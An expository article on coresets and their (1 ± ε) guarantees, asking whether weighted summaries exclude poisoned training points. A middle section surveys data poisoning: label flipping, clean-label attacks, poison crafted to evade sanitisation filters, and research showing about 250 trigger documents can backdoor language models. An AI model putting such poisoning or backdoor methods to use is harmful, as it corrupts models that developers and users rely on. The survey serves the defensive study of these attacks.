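# Coresets: weighted summaries of training data, their (1 ± ε) guarantee, and whether they can exclude poisoned points

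## Training data, costs and poisoned points

A coreset is a small weighted set of points that stands in for a much larger dataset. An algorithm that would take too long on the full data can run on the coreset instead and find an answer of nearly the same quality. Computer scientists developed coresets in the early 2000s for problems in geometry and later applied them to clustering, regression and the training of neural networks. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a few training examples to change what a model learns. When people build a coreset from data they have not vetted, it may include the poisoned points or leave them out.

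### Learning as minimising a cost

Most machine learning comes down to choosing, out of a great many candidate solutions, the one with the lowest total loss on the data. A candidate solution is any answer the problem allows, such as the position of a cluster centre or a setting of all the parameters in a neural network. The loss is a non-negative number that measures how badly a candidate solution c does on a single data point x. Adding up the losses over a dataset D gives the cost:

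f(D, c) = Σ loss(x, c), summed over all points x in D

Clustering is a convenient first example because it needs no labels. In k-means clustering, the task is to place k centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Har-Peled and Mazumdar (2003), in *Coresets for k-Means and k-Median Clustering and their Applications*, point out that the best single centre is the centre of mass, which for numbers on a line is the ordinary mean. This is because the derivative of Σ(x − c)² with respect to c is −2Σ(x − c), which is zero exactly when c is the mean. Moving c away from the mean raises the sum by n(c − mean)², where n is the number of points. There is no such formula for more than one centre. Feldman (2020), in *Introduction to Core-sets*, notes that k-means is NP-hard when k is part of the input, so nobody expects an algorithm that is both exact and fast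 on every dataset.

Supervised learning fits the same description. Each data point is an input paired with its label, and the loss measures how far the model's prediction is from the label.

The test case throughout is a dataset of 100 numbers on a line: 49 at −1, 49 at +1, and 2 at 100. An attacker planted the two at 100, and the other 98 are clean. The problem is to find the centre c that minimises the cost, which is the sum of squared distances from the points to c. For the clean points alone, the best centre is their mean, 0, where the cost is 98. The planted points move the mean to 2, which is much worse for the clean points because it raises their cost to 490. But the cost over all 100 points is lower at c = 2 (19,698) than at c = 0 (20,098), so c = 2 is the correct solution for the tampered data.

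The damage takes another form if the problem allows two centres. The best pair for the clean data is −1 and +1, with a cost of zero. Adding the two planted points changes the best pair to 0 and 100, so one centre covers only the planted points and the other has to cover all 98 clean points.

### Weights, and why people summarise data

A weight is a number that multiplies a point's loss before it enters the sum. An ordinary point has weight 1. A point at −1 with weight 49 contributes exactly as much as 49 separate points at −1, so three weighted points (−1 with weight 49, +1 with weight 49, 100 with weight 2) reproduce the cost of the whole test dataset for every centre. Real data seldom contain so many exact repeats, so a practical summary uses one point to represent many nearby points and accepts a small error. Feldman intuitively interprets a positive weight as the number of input points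 that a coreset point represents. In many constructions, this number is an average or an estimate and need not be whole.

A slow algorithm becomes practical when run on a coreset instead of the full data. A fast but unreliable algorithm gives better results, because an analyst can try many starting positions on the coreset in the time one run on the full data would take. Saving memory matters as much as saving time. A data stream contains too many points to store, so a program has to keep a running summary, and Har-Peled and Mazumdar maintain a coreset of the stream so far. When data is spread across many machines, each machine can summarise its own share. For the kinds of coreset that Feldman calls composable, the union of these summaries is a coreset for all of the data, which can be compressed again.

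The word "coreset" is slightly older than the theory's standard references. Feldman credits it to Pankaj Agarwal, Sariel Har-Peled and Kasturi Varadarajan, but Bădoiu, Har-Peled and Indyk (2002) had already used it in the title of *Approximate Clustering via Core-Sets*. They showed, among other things, that a few points are enough to find nearly the smallest ball enclosing a dataset, and that the number needed depends only on the desired accuracy, not on the number of dimensions. It is hard to settle who used the word first, because preliminary versions of the work by Agarwal's group circulated before the journal version was published.

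The general framework appeared in that journal version. Agarwal, Har-Peled and Varadarajan (2004), in *Approximating extent measures of points*, studied measures of how far a set of points extends, such as its diameter (the largest distance between any two points), its width, or the size of the smallest box around it. For such a measure μ and an error ε, their technique quickly computes a small subset Q of the dataset P with (1 − ε)μ(P) ≤ μ(Q) ≤ μ(P).

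Random sampling does not guarantee this. Agarwal, Har-Peled and Varadarajan (2005) explain in *Geometric Approximation via Coresets* that classical sampling methods can fail to pick up points that give a good approximation to the diameter. The test dataset, for example, has a diameter of 101. Ten points drawn at random, without replacement, will miss both points at 100 about 81 per cent of the time, and the diameter of the sample is then at most 2. A coreset for diameter therefore has to keep the extreme points, even if they are poisoned.

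In clustering, by contrast, every point adds to the cost, including the many in the middle. Har-Peled and Mazumdar extended coresets to clustering in *On coresets for k-means and k-median clustering* (2004). For any choice of k centres, the cost of their weighted set is within a factor 1 ± ε of the cost of the original data.

### What an attacker can do to training data

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage of a learning algorithm. It says the first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In another early case, researchers wrote spam that contained long sequences of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on these messages then blocked more legitimate ones.

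Both attacks were meant to cause general damage, which NIST calls availability poisoning. The test dataset is another example, and the most similar attacks in NIST's catalogue are those on anomaly detectors that measure distance from a centroid. Suppose such a detector flagged any point more than 1.5 from the centre. It would accept all 98 clean points with the centre at 0, but with the centre at 2 it would flag every point at −1 and accept a reading of 3 that it should have flagged.

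The simplest way to poison a labelled dataset is to change its labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes this attack, called label flipping, as altering selected labels while leaving the data unchanged. Deep networks are vulnerable because they have no inherent means of telling a correct label from a wrong one and will fit either. It is less clear how many labels an attacker must flip. The same survey reports that flipping a small fraction of spam labels significantly degrades a spam filter, while NIST warns that label flipping may need a large percentage of the data to reduce a model's overall performance.

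In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software then labels it. The attacker can only do damage through the file's content. Checking the labels will not expose the attack, since they may all be correct.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a phrase or a small pattern in the corner of an image. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, describe it as a "secondary task" that the model learns alongside the one its developers intended. The attacker may plant it using training examples with wrong or correct labels. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a model with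 a backdoor may keep strong accuracy on clean data while remaining compromised on the inputs the attacker chose. Ordinary testing can therefore miss the backdoor. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked test cases on which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted.

Very few poisoned examples may be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the training text. A hundred documents did not produce a working backdoor. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model,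 the poison made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text, compared with 2 per cent of the test dataset.

### Poisoned, distant, mislabelled, harmful

A point is poisoned if an attacker inserted or altered it to change what the model learns. A filter has no access to a point's history, so it has to use some visible property instead. Three properties often serve as substitutes, and each picks out a different set of points.

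One is distance. An outlier is a point far from most of the data, by whatever measure the cost function uses, and it may have an innocent origin. If two working instruments had correctly recorded a value of 100, the test dataset would contain the same numbers, and no calculation on them could tell the two cases apart. Poisoned points can also sit close to clean data. In the test problem this greatly reduces the attacker's influence, since two planted points at 3 would move the mean only to 0.06, but the same limit does not carry over to classifiers. Koh and Steinhardt (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, placed poisoned points near one another so that they would not look isolated, and chose their positions by an optimisation constrained to evade the detectors. With 3 per cent of the data poisoned, they raised the error of a spam classifier from 3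 to 24 per cent and that of a film review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent. The attacks got past common anomaly detectors, including ones based on nearest neighbours and on training loss.

Many cleaning methods rely on the assumption that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones, according to NIST. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) objects that these methods depend on poison lying far from clean points, either in the raw inputs or in the features a model computes from them. A test in *Witches' Brew* (2020) shows how badly this assumption can fail. An outlier detector removed 500 images from a pool that included poisoned images, drawn from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. On average, 248 of the 500 were poisoned, compared with the 200 that removing 500 at random would have caught.

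Wrong labels don't reliably identify poisoned points either, because many are honest mistakes by annotators. A flipped label usually belongs to an ordinary input, so a filter that checks only the inputs will pass it. A filter that compares each label with those of neighbouring points may catch it, but clean-label poison gives that filter little to detect.

Souly and colleagues tested poisoned data both with and without openly harmful content. Each poisoned document in their pretraining runs opened with up to a thousand characters of ordinary public text, followed by the trigger and a few hundred random tokens. These documents contain nothing offensive for a content filter to detect. In a later stage of training, in which a model learns to refuse dangerous requests, the planted examples were harmful questions with harmful answers. The clean data at that stage also included harmful questions,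 paired with refusals. A filter that deleted every example with a harmful question would remove the poison along with the examples that teach the model to refuse.

### The hope that compression filters

A coreset looks attractive as a defence because it does not require anyone to specify what poison looks like. The reasoning is that a summary keeps what is typical of a dataset, while planted points are few and serve a different purpose from the rest, so a small enough summary might leave them out. Zhao and Wressnegger base a defence for image classifiers on a version of this idea. They argue that poisoned examples are rarer than benign ones and that a model becomes confident about the poisoned ones sooner, so selecting the most informative examples should favour benign ones. They also warn that selecting examples to cover the whole range of the data makes it more likely to include poison.

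The test dataset shows why the hope that coresets exclude poisoned points needs checking. The points at 100 are only 2 per cent of the data, so a summary made of typical points would leave them out and put the centre near 0. But a coreset has to reproduce the total cost, and these points account for 97.5 per cent of it at the best centre.

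## The guarantee for every candidate solution

To reproduce the total cost of a dataset, a summary has to come close to it wherever the centre goes. Let S be a weighted set of points, and let f(S, c) be its weighted cost. S is an ε-coreset of the dataset D if

|f(S, c) − f(D, c)| ≤ ε · f(D, c) for every candidate solution c

With ε = 0.1, the summary's cost is within 10 per cent of the true cost for every candidate solution. Prabhu, Schwiegelshohn and Shyam (2026), in *Approximation Preserving Coresets*, call such a summary a strong coreset, to distinguish it from weaker kinds whose guarantee covers only good solutions or only the best one. Har-Peled and Mazumdar set this condition for clustering, and *Sensitivity Sampling with Predictions for k-Means Clustering* (2026) still uses it unchanged. Every dataset is a coreset of itself, as Bachem, Lucic and Krause (2017) observe in *Practical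 Coreset Constructions for Machine Learning*, so an ε-coreset always exists and the difficulty is finding a small one.

### Weights, relative error and chance

The weights have to add up to roughly the number of data points, because when the centre is very far away, all the data points are at about the same distance from it and the cost is roughly the total weight times that distance squared. A coreset of the test dataset with ε = 0.1 therefore needs a total weight between 90 and 110. Subsets without weights rarely do as well. Jubran, Maalouf and Feldman (2019), in *Introduction to Coresets*, point out that the mean of even three points on a line is not generally the mean of a smaller unweighted subset. Weights are normally non-negative. Feldman warns that negative weights can make the optimisation non-convex, in which case a solver that only moves downhill may stop at a poor solution.

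The permitted error is a share of the cost, so it varies with the candidate. At c = 2 the test dataset costs 19,698, and the summary may be off by about 1,970. At c = 100 the cost is 980,098, and the summary may be off by about 98,000. If a candidate fits the data perfectly, no error is allowed. For example, with two centres, the pair −1 and +1 fits the 98 clean points alone at zero cost, so every point with positive weight in a coreset for that problem must be exactly at −1 or +1.

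An additive error, by contrast, is the same fixed allowance for every candidate. Phillips's *Coresets and Sketches* describes it for density estimation, where a summary has to reproduce the fraction of the data inside any region. With an additive error of 0.05, a region holding 2 per cent of the data may come out as empty. A relative error of 0.1 would keep the answer between 1.8 and 2.2 per cent. Lightweight coresets, which are used for clustering, measure the error against the cost of the best single centre. According to Prabhu and colleagues, they are smaller but work best on data that do not cluster well. On the test dataset, an error of a tenth of the one-centre cost would be 1,970, about twenty times the cost of the best pair of centres (98).

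Many constructions draw S at random, so S may fail to be a coreset. The theorems for these constructions include a failure probability δ, and guarantee that with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds for all c at once. If δ = 0.01, at most one draw in a hundred fails, and a successful draw satisfies the inequality for every candidate, not just 99 per cent of them. Feldman notes that the size of a coreset typically depends on the logarithm of 1/δ, so reducing δ usually makes the coreset only a little larger.

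### How good the summary's best solution is

Most people build a coreset in order to optimise on it. Let c* be the best solution for the full data and c_S the best solution for the summary. The analyst finds c_S and wants to know what it costs on D. Bachem and colleagues derive the answer in three steps:

1. f(D, c_S) ≤ f(S, c_S) / (1 − ε), because the summary's cost for c_S is at least 1 − ε times the true one.
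2. f(S, c_S) ≤ f(S, c*), because c_S is the best solution on S.
3. f(S, c*) ≤ (1 + ε) f(D, c*), because the summary's cost for c* is at most 1 + ε times the true one.

Together these give

f(D, c_S) ≤ (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) · f(D, c*)

For ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, so the solution optimised on the summary has an objective value on the full data at most 22 per cent above the optimum. The factor is about 1.02 for ε = 0.01 and 3 for ε = 0.5. For ε below 1/3 it is at most 1 + 3ε, the form Bachem and colleagues state.

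This bound holds for any non-negative cost, but it can be much too loose for a particular problem. On the test dataset, a factor of 1.22 would allow the summary's best centre to be as far as 6.6 from the true optimum at 2. The inequality must also hold at every other centre, which rules out most of that range. Suppose the total weight of S is 100 and its mean is 2 + d. Then f(S, c) − f(D, c) is a straight line in c with slope −200d, and it has to stay between −0.1 · f(D, c) and +0.1 · f(D, c). Any line steeper than about 281 leaves that band somewhere, so d can be at most 1.40, and the summary's best centre costs at most 1 per cent more than the true optimum.

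Finding c_S exactly may be infeasible, since k-means is hard even on modest datasets. If the solver guarantees only a cost within a factor α of the best on S, the second step gains a factor of α, and the final bound becomes α(1 + ε)/(1 − ε). With α = 2 and ε = 0.1, the solution costs at most about 2.44 times the optimum on D. The same S works for every such algorithm, whatever its α. Some popular heuristics have no such guarantee, but the first step still applies to whatever they return. If a solution costs 900 on a summary with ε = 0.1, its true cost is at most 1,000, but we don't know how much better another solution might be.

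### One fixed candidate or all of them

The guarantee must hold for every candidate solution, even though the derivation uses the inequality only at c* and c_S. Nobody knows c* in advance, and c_S depends on which summary the construction produces, so a guarantee for candidates chosen beforehand does not cover c_S.

Accuracy at one fixed candidate is also easy to achieve. At c = 2, the test dataset has a cost of 19,698. The single point 100 with weight 2.051 has the same cost there, and so does the single point −1 with weight 2,188.7. More generally, Bachem and colleagues show that if each point's probability of selection is proportional to its loss at the fixed candidate, and its weight is the inverse of that probability, every draw gives the exact cost. Such a summary can be useless at other candidates. If the summary is the single point 100, its best centre is 100, where the cost of the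 real data is about 50 times the minimum.

A more balanced summary can fail too. *Sensitivity Sampling for k-Means* (Bansal, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of n points in n dimensions, each lying one unit from the origin along its own axis. If n = 100, a summary might keep 25 of the points with weight 4 each. Its cost is exactly right when the centre is at the origin (100) or at the mean of the data (99). But if the centre is one unit from the origin in the average direction of the 25 kept points, each kept point is at a squared distance of 1.6 from it, and each discarded point at 2. The true cost is then 190, but the summary gives 160, 16 per cent too low. Someone who picks the centre after seeing the summary can place it nearer the kept points in this way. The paper proves that, when n = 1/ε², a coreset made of non-negatively weighted data points must keep a constant fraction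 of the dataset.

The two kinds of guarantee have standard names, "for each" and "for all". *On Sketching Quadratic Forms* (2015), which concerns summaries of matrices, defines a "for each" guarantee as one where any query fixed in advance succeeds with high probability. Under a "for all" guarantee, one summary succeeds on every query simultaneously. The choice of guarantee can greatly change the size of the summary.

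A summary usually has to be larger to be accurate for every candidate at once, because the small risks of error at each candidate add up. If a random summary has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at each of 1,000 candidates, nearly every draw may be wrong about at least one of them. Prabhu and colleagues show that for k-means, a sample can cover N candidates at once if its size grows with log N. There are infinitely many places to put a centre, so proofs usually replace them with a finite net, a list of candidates dense enough that accuracy on the list implies accuracy everywhere in between. The list is very long and includes what Prabhu and colleagues call "highly pathological solutions", which no reasonable algorithm would return. They argue that most users don't need this protection, even though it makes their summaries larger.

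### What an analyst can do without the data

The guarantee is useful when the problem changes after the original data are gone. An analyst may learn, for example, that the centres have to avoid certain areas or lie close to particular points. Feldman says a coreset can handle such constraints even if its builder knew nothing about them. The three-step derivation still holds, with c* and c_S now the best allowed solutions. If positive centres are ruled out for the test dataset, the best allowed centre is 0, with a cost of 20,098. The best allowed centre found on a coreset with ε = 0.1 then has a cost of at most 24,564 on the full dataset. Bachem and colleagues consider this an important practical advantage of strong coresets over weak ones, because existing algorithms for constrained problems can run on strong coresets.

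The constraint must limit which solutions are allowed without changing the cost function. A cap on the number of points in a cluster does not qualify, because it can force a point to a more distant centre, which changes the cost of a given set of centres. Bansal and colleagues cite separate work on coresets for such problems.

Machine learning methods often add a penalty for complicated solutions, and this does not weaken the guarantee. If the penalty r(c) is non-negative and depends only on c, it adds the same amount to the cost on the full data and the cost on the coreset. The difference between the two costs stays the same, so the relative error cannot increase. Feldman also notes that a coreset for k centres is a coreset for any smaller number, because a solution with fewer centres can be written as one with k centres, some of which coincide. An analyst can therefore use one coreset to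 choose the number of centres, up to k.

The candidate with the lower cost on S is guaranteed to have the lower cost on D only if the ratio of the two costs on S is larger than (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). On the test dataset, the cost of c = 0 is 2 per cent higher than that of c = 2. A coreset with ε = 0.1 may therefore rank the two in either order, and the guarantee ensures the correct order only when ε is about 0.01 or less.

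The inequality is also why coresets of separate datasets can be combined. At any c, the costs of the two datasets add, and so do the permitted errors, so the union of the two coresets is an ε-coreset of the combined data. This works only if the guarantee holds at every c, because the best centre for the combined data may be a poor one for each part. Compressing a coreset a second time multiplies the error factors, so two rounds at ε = 0.1 can overstate a cost by up to 21 per cent.

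### Adding a constant

Feldman, Schmidt and Sohler (2018), in *Turning Big data into tiny data*, generalised the definition by allowing a constant Δ alongside the weighted points:

(1 − ε) f(D, c) ≤ f(S, c) + Δ ≤ (1 + ε) f(D, c) for every candidate solution c

The constant Δ may depend on the data, ε and the type of problem, but it must be the same for every c. The sum f(S, c) + Δ must still be within a factor 1 ± ε of the true cost, so Δ is not an additive error.

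The test dataset needs only one point under this definition. Moving the centre away from the mean adds the number of points times the squared distance moved, so

f(D, c) = 19,698 + 100(c − 2)²

The second term is the cost of a single point at 2 with weight 100. Together with Δ = 19,698, that point gives the exact cost for every centre, so ε is zero, even though no data point lies at 2.

The constant Δ does not change which centre is best on S. The bound of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) also still holds, because the second step remains true when Δ is added to both sides. An analyst who wants actual costs, or ratios between them, needs to add Δ. For example, without Δ, the point at 2 has a cost of zero when c = 2.

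Feldman, Schmidt and Sohler designed their method for data with many dimensions. They divide the data into a structured part and a "pseudorandom" part that has roughly the same cost under every solution. The method projects the points onto a well-chosen lower-dimensional subspace and includes the cost of the projection in Δ. For most of the problems they treat, the size of the resulting coreset does not depend on the number of data points or dimensions. But the constant does not always help. *Towards Optimal Lower Bounds for k-median and k-means Coresets* (2022) constructs clustering problems in which Δ has to be negligible, and its lower bound on coreset size holds with or without the constant.

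Extra points can also replace the constant. Two points with weight 50 each, neither of them in the data, can be placed at about −12.03 and 16.03. Their mean is 2 and their cost there is 19,698, so they reproduce the one-centre cost exactly.

All these summaries work because the one-centre cost depends on only three numbers, as Jubran and colleagues show: the total weight, the weighted sum of the points and the weighted sum of their squares. For the test dataset these are 100, 200 and 20,098. Any weighted set with the same three totals is an exact summary. In d dimensions, a weighted subset of the data needs at most d + 2 points to match the totals, or d + 3 if the weights must be non-negative. For the three distinct values in the test dataset, the only weights that match the totals are 49, 49 and 2. Exact subsets can be large when there are many dimensions. *Introduction to Coresets: Approximated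 Mean* (2021) lists a sampled alternative whose size grows only with the logarithm of d, but it has an error ε and a failure probability δ.

A coreset is defined for a particular loss and a particular family of solutions. The three-point summary only merges identical points, so it remains exact for two centres, or ten, or for absolute distances instead of squared ones. The single point at 2 can fail when the problem changes. With centres at 0 and 100, the test dataset has a loss of 98, but the point and its constant give 20,098.

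For k centres, the natural extension is to keep the mean of each cluster, weighted by the cluster's size, and to set Δ to the cost of the best clustering. With two centres, the summary of the test dataset is a point at 0 with weight 98, a point at 100 with weight 2, and Δ = 98. Bansal and colleagues explain that the summary is exact as long as all the points in each cluster have the same nearest centre. Centres at −14 and +14 split the clean points between them, and the summary then overstates the cost by about 9 per cent. Bansal and colleagues prove that the error stays within ε if removing one centre would raise the best cost by a factor of more than 1 + 512/ε². For ε = 0.1 that threshold is over 51,000, but the test dataset's factor is 201. The condition is sufficient but plainly not necessary, and they say they did not try to find the best constants.

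### What the inequality leaves open

Feldman reports that newcomers to coresets often wonder why the experiments use only training data and not test data. The definition largely explains this, because it compares two sums over the data in hand, and neither includes new data. If a model fits D well but does badly on new examples, a good coreset will lead the analyst to a similar model. The exact summaries of the test dataset all put the centre at 2, although 0 would suit new clean readings better.

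The inequality also allows S to contain any weighted points that keep the costs within the required bounds. For example, a summary of the test dataset could drop all 49 points at −1 and double the weight at +1, leaving +1 with weight 98 and 100 with weight 2. Its cost differs from the true cost by 196|c|, which is at most about 8 per cent of f(D, c) for any centre, so it is a valid coreset for the one-centre problem at ε = 0.1. Its best centre is 2.98, which costs only 0.5 per cent more than the optimum, even though the summary omits 49 clean points.

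## The guarantee for the best solution only

An analyst who wants one good solution, and doesn't care what the others would cost, can settle for a weaker promise. A single-optimum guarantee covers only c_S, the best solution on the summary S. On the full data, c_S must cost nearly as little as the true best solution c*:

f(D, c_S) ≤ (1 + ε) · f(D, c*)

Every ε-coreset has this property with the slightly larger factor (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), but many summaries with the property are far from being ε-coresets. On the test dataset with one centre, f(D, c) is 19,698 + 100(c − 2)², so with ε = 0.1 a summary has the property if its mean lies between about −2.4 and 6.4. A single clean point at +1 is enough, whatever its weight. Its best centre is 1, and f(D, 1) is 19,798, only 0.5 per cent above the minimum. On the summary, however, f is zero at that centre, so the analyst gets a good centre but cannot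 use the summary to estimate f on the full data.

### Competing definitions

Researchers usually call such a summary a weak coreset, but they don't agree on the term's definition. The definition above covers only the exact optimum on S, which a solver may never find. *Optimal Stable Coresets for Geometric Median via Uniform Sampling* (Carmel, Krauthgamer and Petruschka, 2026) therefore uses two error parameters. In that paper, S is a weak (ε, η)-coreset if every solution within a factor 1 + ε of the best on S is within a factor 1 + η of the best on D. Setting ε to zero gives the optimum-only version.

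A summary can meet the guarantee for the best solution without meeting the guarantee for every solution. For example, a summary with weight 97.03 on the point −1 and weight 2.97 on the point 100 has mean 2, so its best centre is also the best centre for the test dataset. But a solver that stops within 10 per cent of the lowest cost on the summary may return a centre 5.4 away from 2, which costs 15 per cent more than the optimum on the full data.

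Other definitions keep the two-sided cost inequality of an ε-coreset but apply it to fewer candidate solutions. Feldman uses "weak coreset" in this sense, and lets the family of candidates depend on the summary. In clustering, for example, some near-optimal centre is always a combination of a few input points, so a builder can ignore all other centres. *Universal Weak Coreset* (2023) limits the centres to a candidate set J, which leaves at most |J|^k ways to choose k of them. *On Coreset Constructions for the Fuzzy K-Means Problem* (2016) studies a version of k-means where a point can belong partly to several clusters. It attaches an explicit set of solutions to the summary. The inequality must hold for all of them, and at least one must be close to the optimum.

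Feldman uses a separate term, "sparse solution", for a summary that approximates only the optimum, because such summaries are not composable. Suppose one machine holds the 98 clean points of the test dataset and another holds the two at 100. The points −1 and +1, each with weight 1, have the same mean as the first machine's data, and one point at 100 with weight 1 has the same mean as the second's. The union of these two summaries has a mean of 33.3, and the cost of the full data at that point is six times the minimum. This happens because a guarantee for the optimum alone does not control the total weight of each summary.

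### The smallest enclosing ball

The difference between the guarantees is easiest to see in the problem of finding the smallest ball that contains a whole dataset. The objective to minimise is the distance from the ball's centre to the farthest data point. It is a maximum rather than a sum, so repeated points don't change it and a summary needs no weights. The test dataset runs from −1 to 100, so its smallest ball is centred at 49.5 and has a radius of 50.5.

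Phillips describes a greedy construction for this problem. With a stopping rule added, it runs as follows:

1. Put any one data point into S.
2. Find the centre and radius of the smallest ball around S.
3. Find the data point farthest from that centre. If its distance is at most 1 + ε times the radius, stop.
4. Otherwise add that point to S and go back to step 2.

When the procedure stops, every data point is within (1 + ε)r of the centre of the smallest ball enclosing S, where r is that ball's radius. Because S is a subset of the data, r is at most the radius of the smallest ball enclosing all the data. A ball with the same centre as the one around S can therefore enclose all the data with a radius at most 1 + ε times the optimum.

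If the procedure starts at +1 on the test dataset, the first point it adds is the farthest one, at 100, which is poisoned. The ball around these two points has its centre at 50.5 and a radius of 49.5. The points at −1 lie only 4 per cent of the radius outside it, so with ε = 0.1 the procedure stops. Half of the summary is then poison, compared with 2 per cent of the data. Starting from any other clean point gives the same first choice, because the procedure always adds the farthest point.

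An argument that goes back to Bădoiu and colleagues explains why the summary stays small in any number of dimensions. Halldórsson, Matsakis and Veselý (2025), in *Streaming Diameter of High-Dimensional Points*, use a version of it for data streams. It rests on one geometric fact: if a plane cuts the smallest ball around S through its centre, there is a point of S on the surface of each half. (Otherwise the ball could shift away from the empty half and shrink.)

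Let r be the current radius, and suppose the newly added point is more than (1 + ε)r from the current centre. Let K be the distance the centre then moves. The new ball must contain the new point, so its radius is at least (1 + ε)r − K. It must also contain a point that was on the old ball's surface, on the side the centre moved away from, so its radius is at least √(r² + K²). The first bound forces the ball to grow if K is small, and the second does if K is large. For ε = 0.1, the radius grows by at least 0.45 per cent whatever K is. After the first addition the radius is already at least half the optimal one, so at most about 150 more points can be added.

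This simple count grows like 1/ε². Phillips reports a finer analysis that reduces the size to 2/ε, or 20 points for ε = 0.1. *Coresets for 1-Center in ℓ₁ Metrics* (Carmel, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the best possible size as 1/ε. The earlier dataset, with one point a unit out along each axis, shows why the summary can't be much smaller. If a summary keeps m of the points, its centre is √(1 − 1/m) from each kept point and √(1 + 1/m) from each discarded one. The ratio of these distances is about 1 + 1/m, so m must be at least about 1/ε to keep the ratio within 1 + ε.

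### Points spread over a sphere

The uniform guarantee for this problem requires that, for every centre, the distance to the farthest point in D is at most 1 + ε times the distance to the farthest point in S. The standard lower bound uses points spread over the surface of a sphere, and Carmel, Guo and colleagues describe it as folklore.

Suppose points lie on a sphere of radius 1, with any two at least 50 degrees apart as seen from the middle, and a summary leaves out one of them, p. If the centre is placed on the sphere directly opposite p, the distance to p is 2, but every other point is at most 2 cos 25° = 1.81 away. The summary then understates the cost by a factor of at least 1.103, which is too much for ε = 0.1. The same argument applies to every point, so the summary has to keep them all.

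Only seven such points fit on a circle, but the number grows exponentially with the dimension. By a standard covering argument, more than 500 billion fit in 100 dimensions. A single-optimum summary of the same points needs about ten points. In general, Carmel, Guo and colleagues give the size of a strong coreset for this problem as 1/ε raised to a power proportional to the dimension, and no construction can do better on every dataset.

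The summary has to be this large only if the guarantee for every centre must be precise. By the same geometric fact, a summary built to guarantee only the best solution also gives a crude guarantee for every centre. If a centre is at distance K from the centre of S, its true cost is at most K + (1 + ε)r, and its cost on S is at least √(r² + K²). The ratio of these is at most √2 · (1 + ε), so the summary understates the cost of any centre by a factor of about 1.41 at worst. Halldórsson and colleagues achieve a factor of √2 + ε in a single pass over a stream, storing about (1/ε²) log(1/ε) points in any dimension. They cite an earlier proof that a streaming coreset with a factor noticeably below √2 needs memory that grows exponentially with a power of the dimension, unless it stores essentially all the data.

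A single-optimum summary is not always small, however. Carmel, Guo and colleagues studied the same problem with Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each coordinate, and found a strong coreset with no error. For each of the 2^d ways to assign plus or minus signs to d coordinates, it keeps the data point whose signed coordinates have the largest sum. In one dimension, the two sign patterns select 100 and −1 from the test dataset.

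They also proved that for any ε below 1/3, some datasets need exponentially many points even for a weak coreset. With Manhattan distance, a summary can have many optimal centres, some of which are poor for the full data, and the guarantee has to cover them all because a solver might return any of them. If the full dataset has only one optimal centre, 2d points are enough to find it exactly. If the analyst wants only the optimal radius, about (1/ε²) log(1/ε) points are enough in any dimension.

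Whether a small weak coreset exists can depend as much on the number of centres as on the distance. *Coresets for Continuous k-Center in Hyperbolic Space* (2026) constructs datasets in this curved space whose only weak coreset, when there are two or more centres, is the whole dataset. The size of these datasets grows exponentially with the dimension.

### The gap for sums of squared distances

For one k-means centre, the gap between the two guarantees is much smaller. If the summary is m equally weighted points drawn at random with replacement, the squared distance between its mean and the true mean averages 1/m of the variance of the data. The k-means objective rises with that squared distance, so its value at the summary's best centre averages 1 + 1/m times the optimum. Since the relative excess averages 1/m, it exceeds ε with probability at most 1/(mε). A sample of 1/(εδ) points therefore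 gives a centre within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of the size of the dataset or its dimension.

*Coresets for k-Means* (2026) shows that this is the right order of magnitude for random samples. A strong coreset made of weighted data points may need about 1/ε² points, as the dataset with one point on each axis showed. For ε = 0.01, a random sample needs roughly a hundred points, while a strong coreset may need roughly ten thousand.

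Carmel, Krauthgamer and Petruschka point out that building a strong coreset always requires reading every data point, because a single extremely distant one would have to be included. By contrast, a random sample can be a weak coreset even if most of the data was never read.

With more than one centre, random sampling becomes risky because a sample can miss small clusters. If a sample of the test dataset contains neither planted point, both centres fitted to it are at +1 or below. The clustering objective for those centres on the full data is then at least 200 times the two-centre minimum.

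### When the question changes

A summary that guarantees only the best solution can mislead an analyst who adds a constraint later. Suppose the summary of the test dataset is the single point −1. The best centre for this summary has a cost on the full data 4.6 per cent above the optimum, so the summary meets the guarantee for ε = 0.1. The analyst then learns that the centre must be at either −14 or 13. The site at −14 is closer to −1, so it has the lower cost on the summary and the analyst chooses it. On the full data, its cost is 45,298, which is 42 per cent higher than the 31,798 for the site at 13.

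A summary that gives the exact best solution can still rank two other candidates in the wrong order. For example, the smallest ball around the points (−1, 0) and (1, 0) is also the smallest ball around those two points plus (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first two points can serve as a summary of all four. To cover the summary, a ball centred at (0, 1) must have a radius of 1.41 and one centred at (0.6, 0) must have a radius of 1.6, so the first centre looks better. To cover all four points, the radii must be 2 and 1.6, so the second is better. The summary understates the radius at (0, 1) by a factor of √2, the largest error possible when the summary's smallest ball contains all the data.

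Such constraints are common. Carmel, Krauthgamer and Petruschka list problems in which the centre must be one of the data points, lie in a given subspace, or have only a few non-zero coordinates. A weak coreset guarantees nothing in these cases, because the best allowed solution may be far from the best overall.

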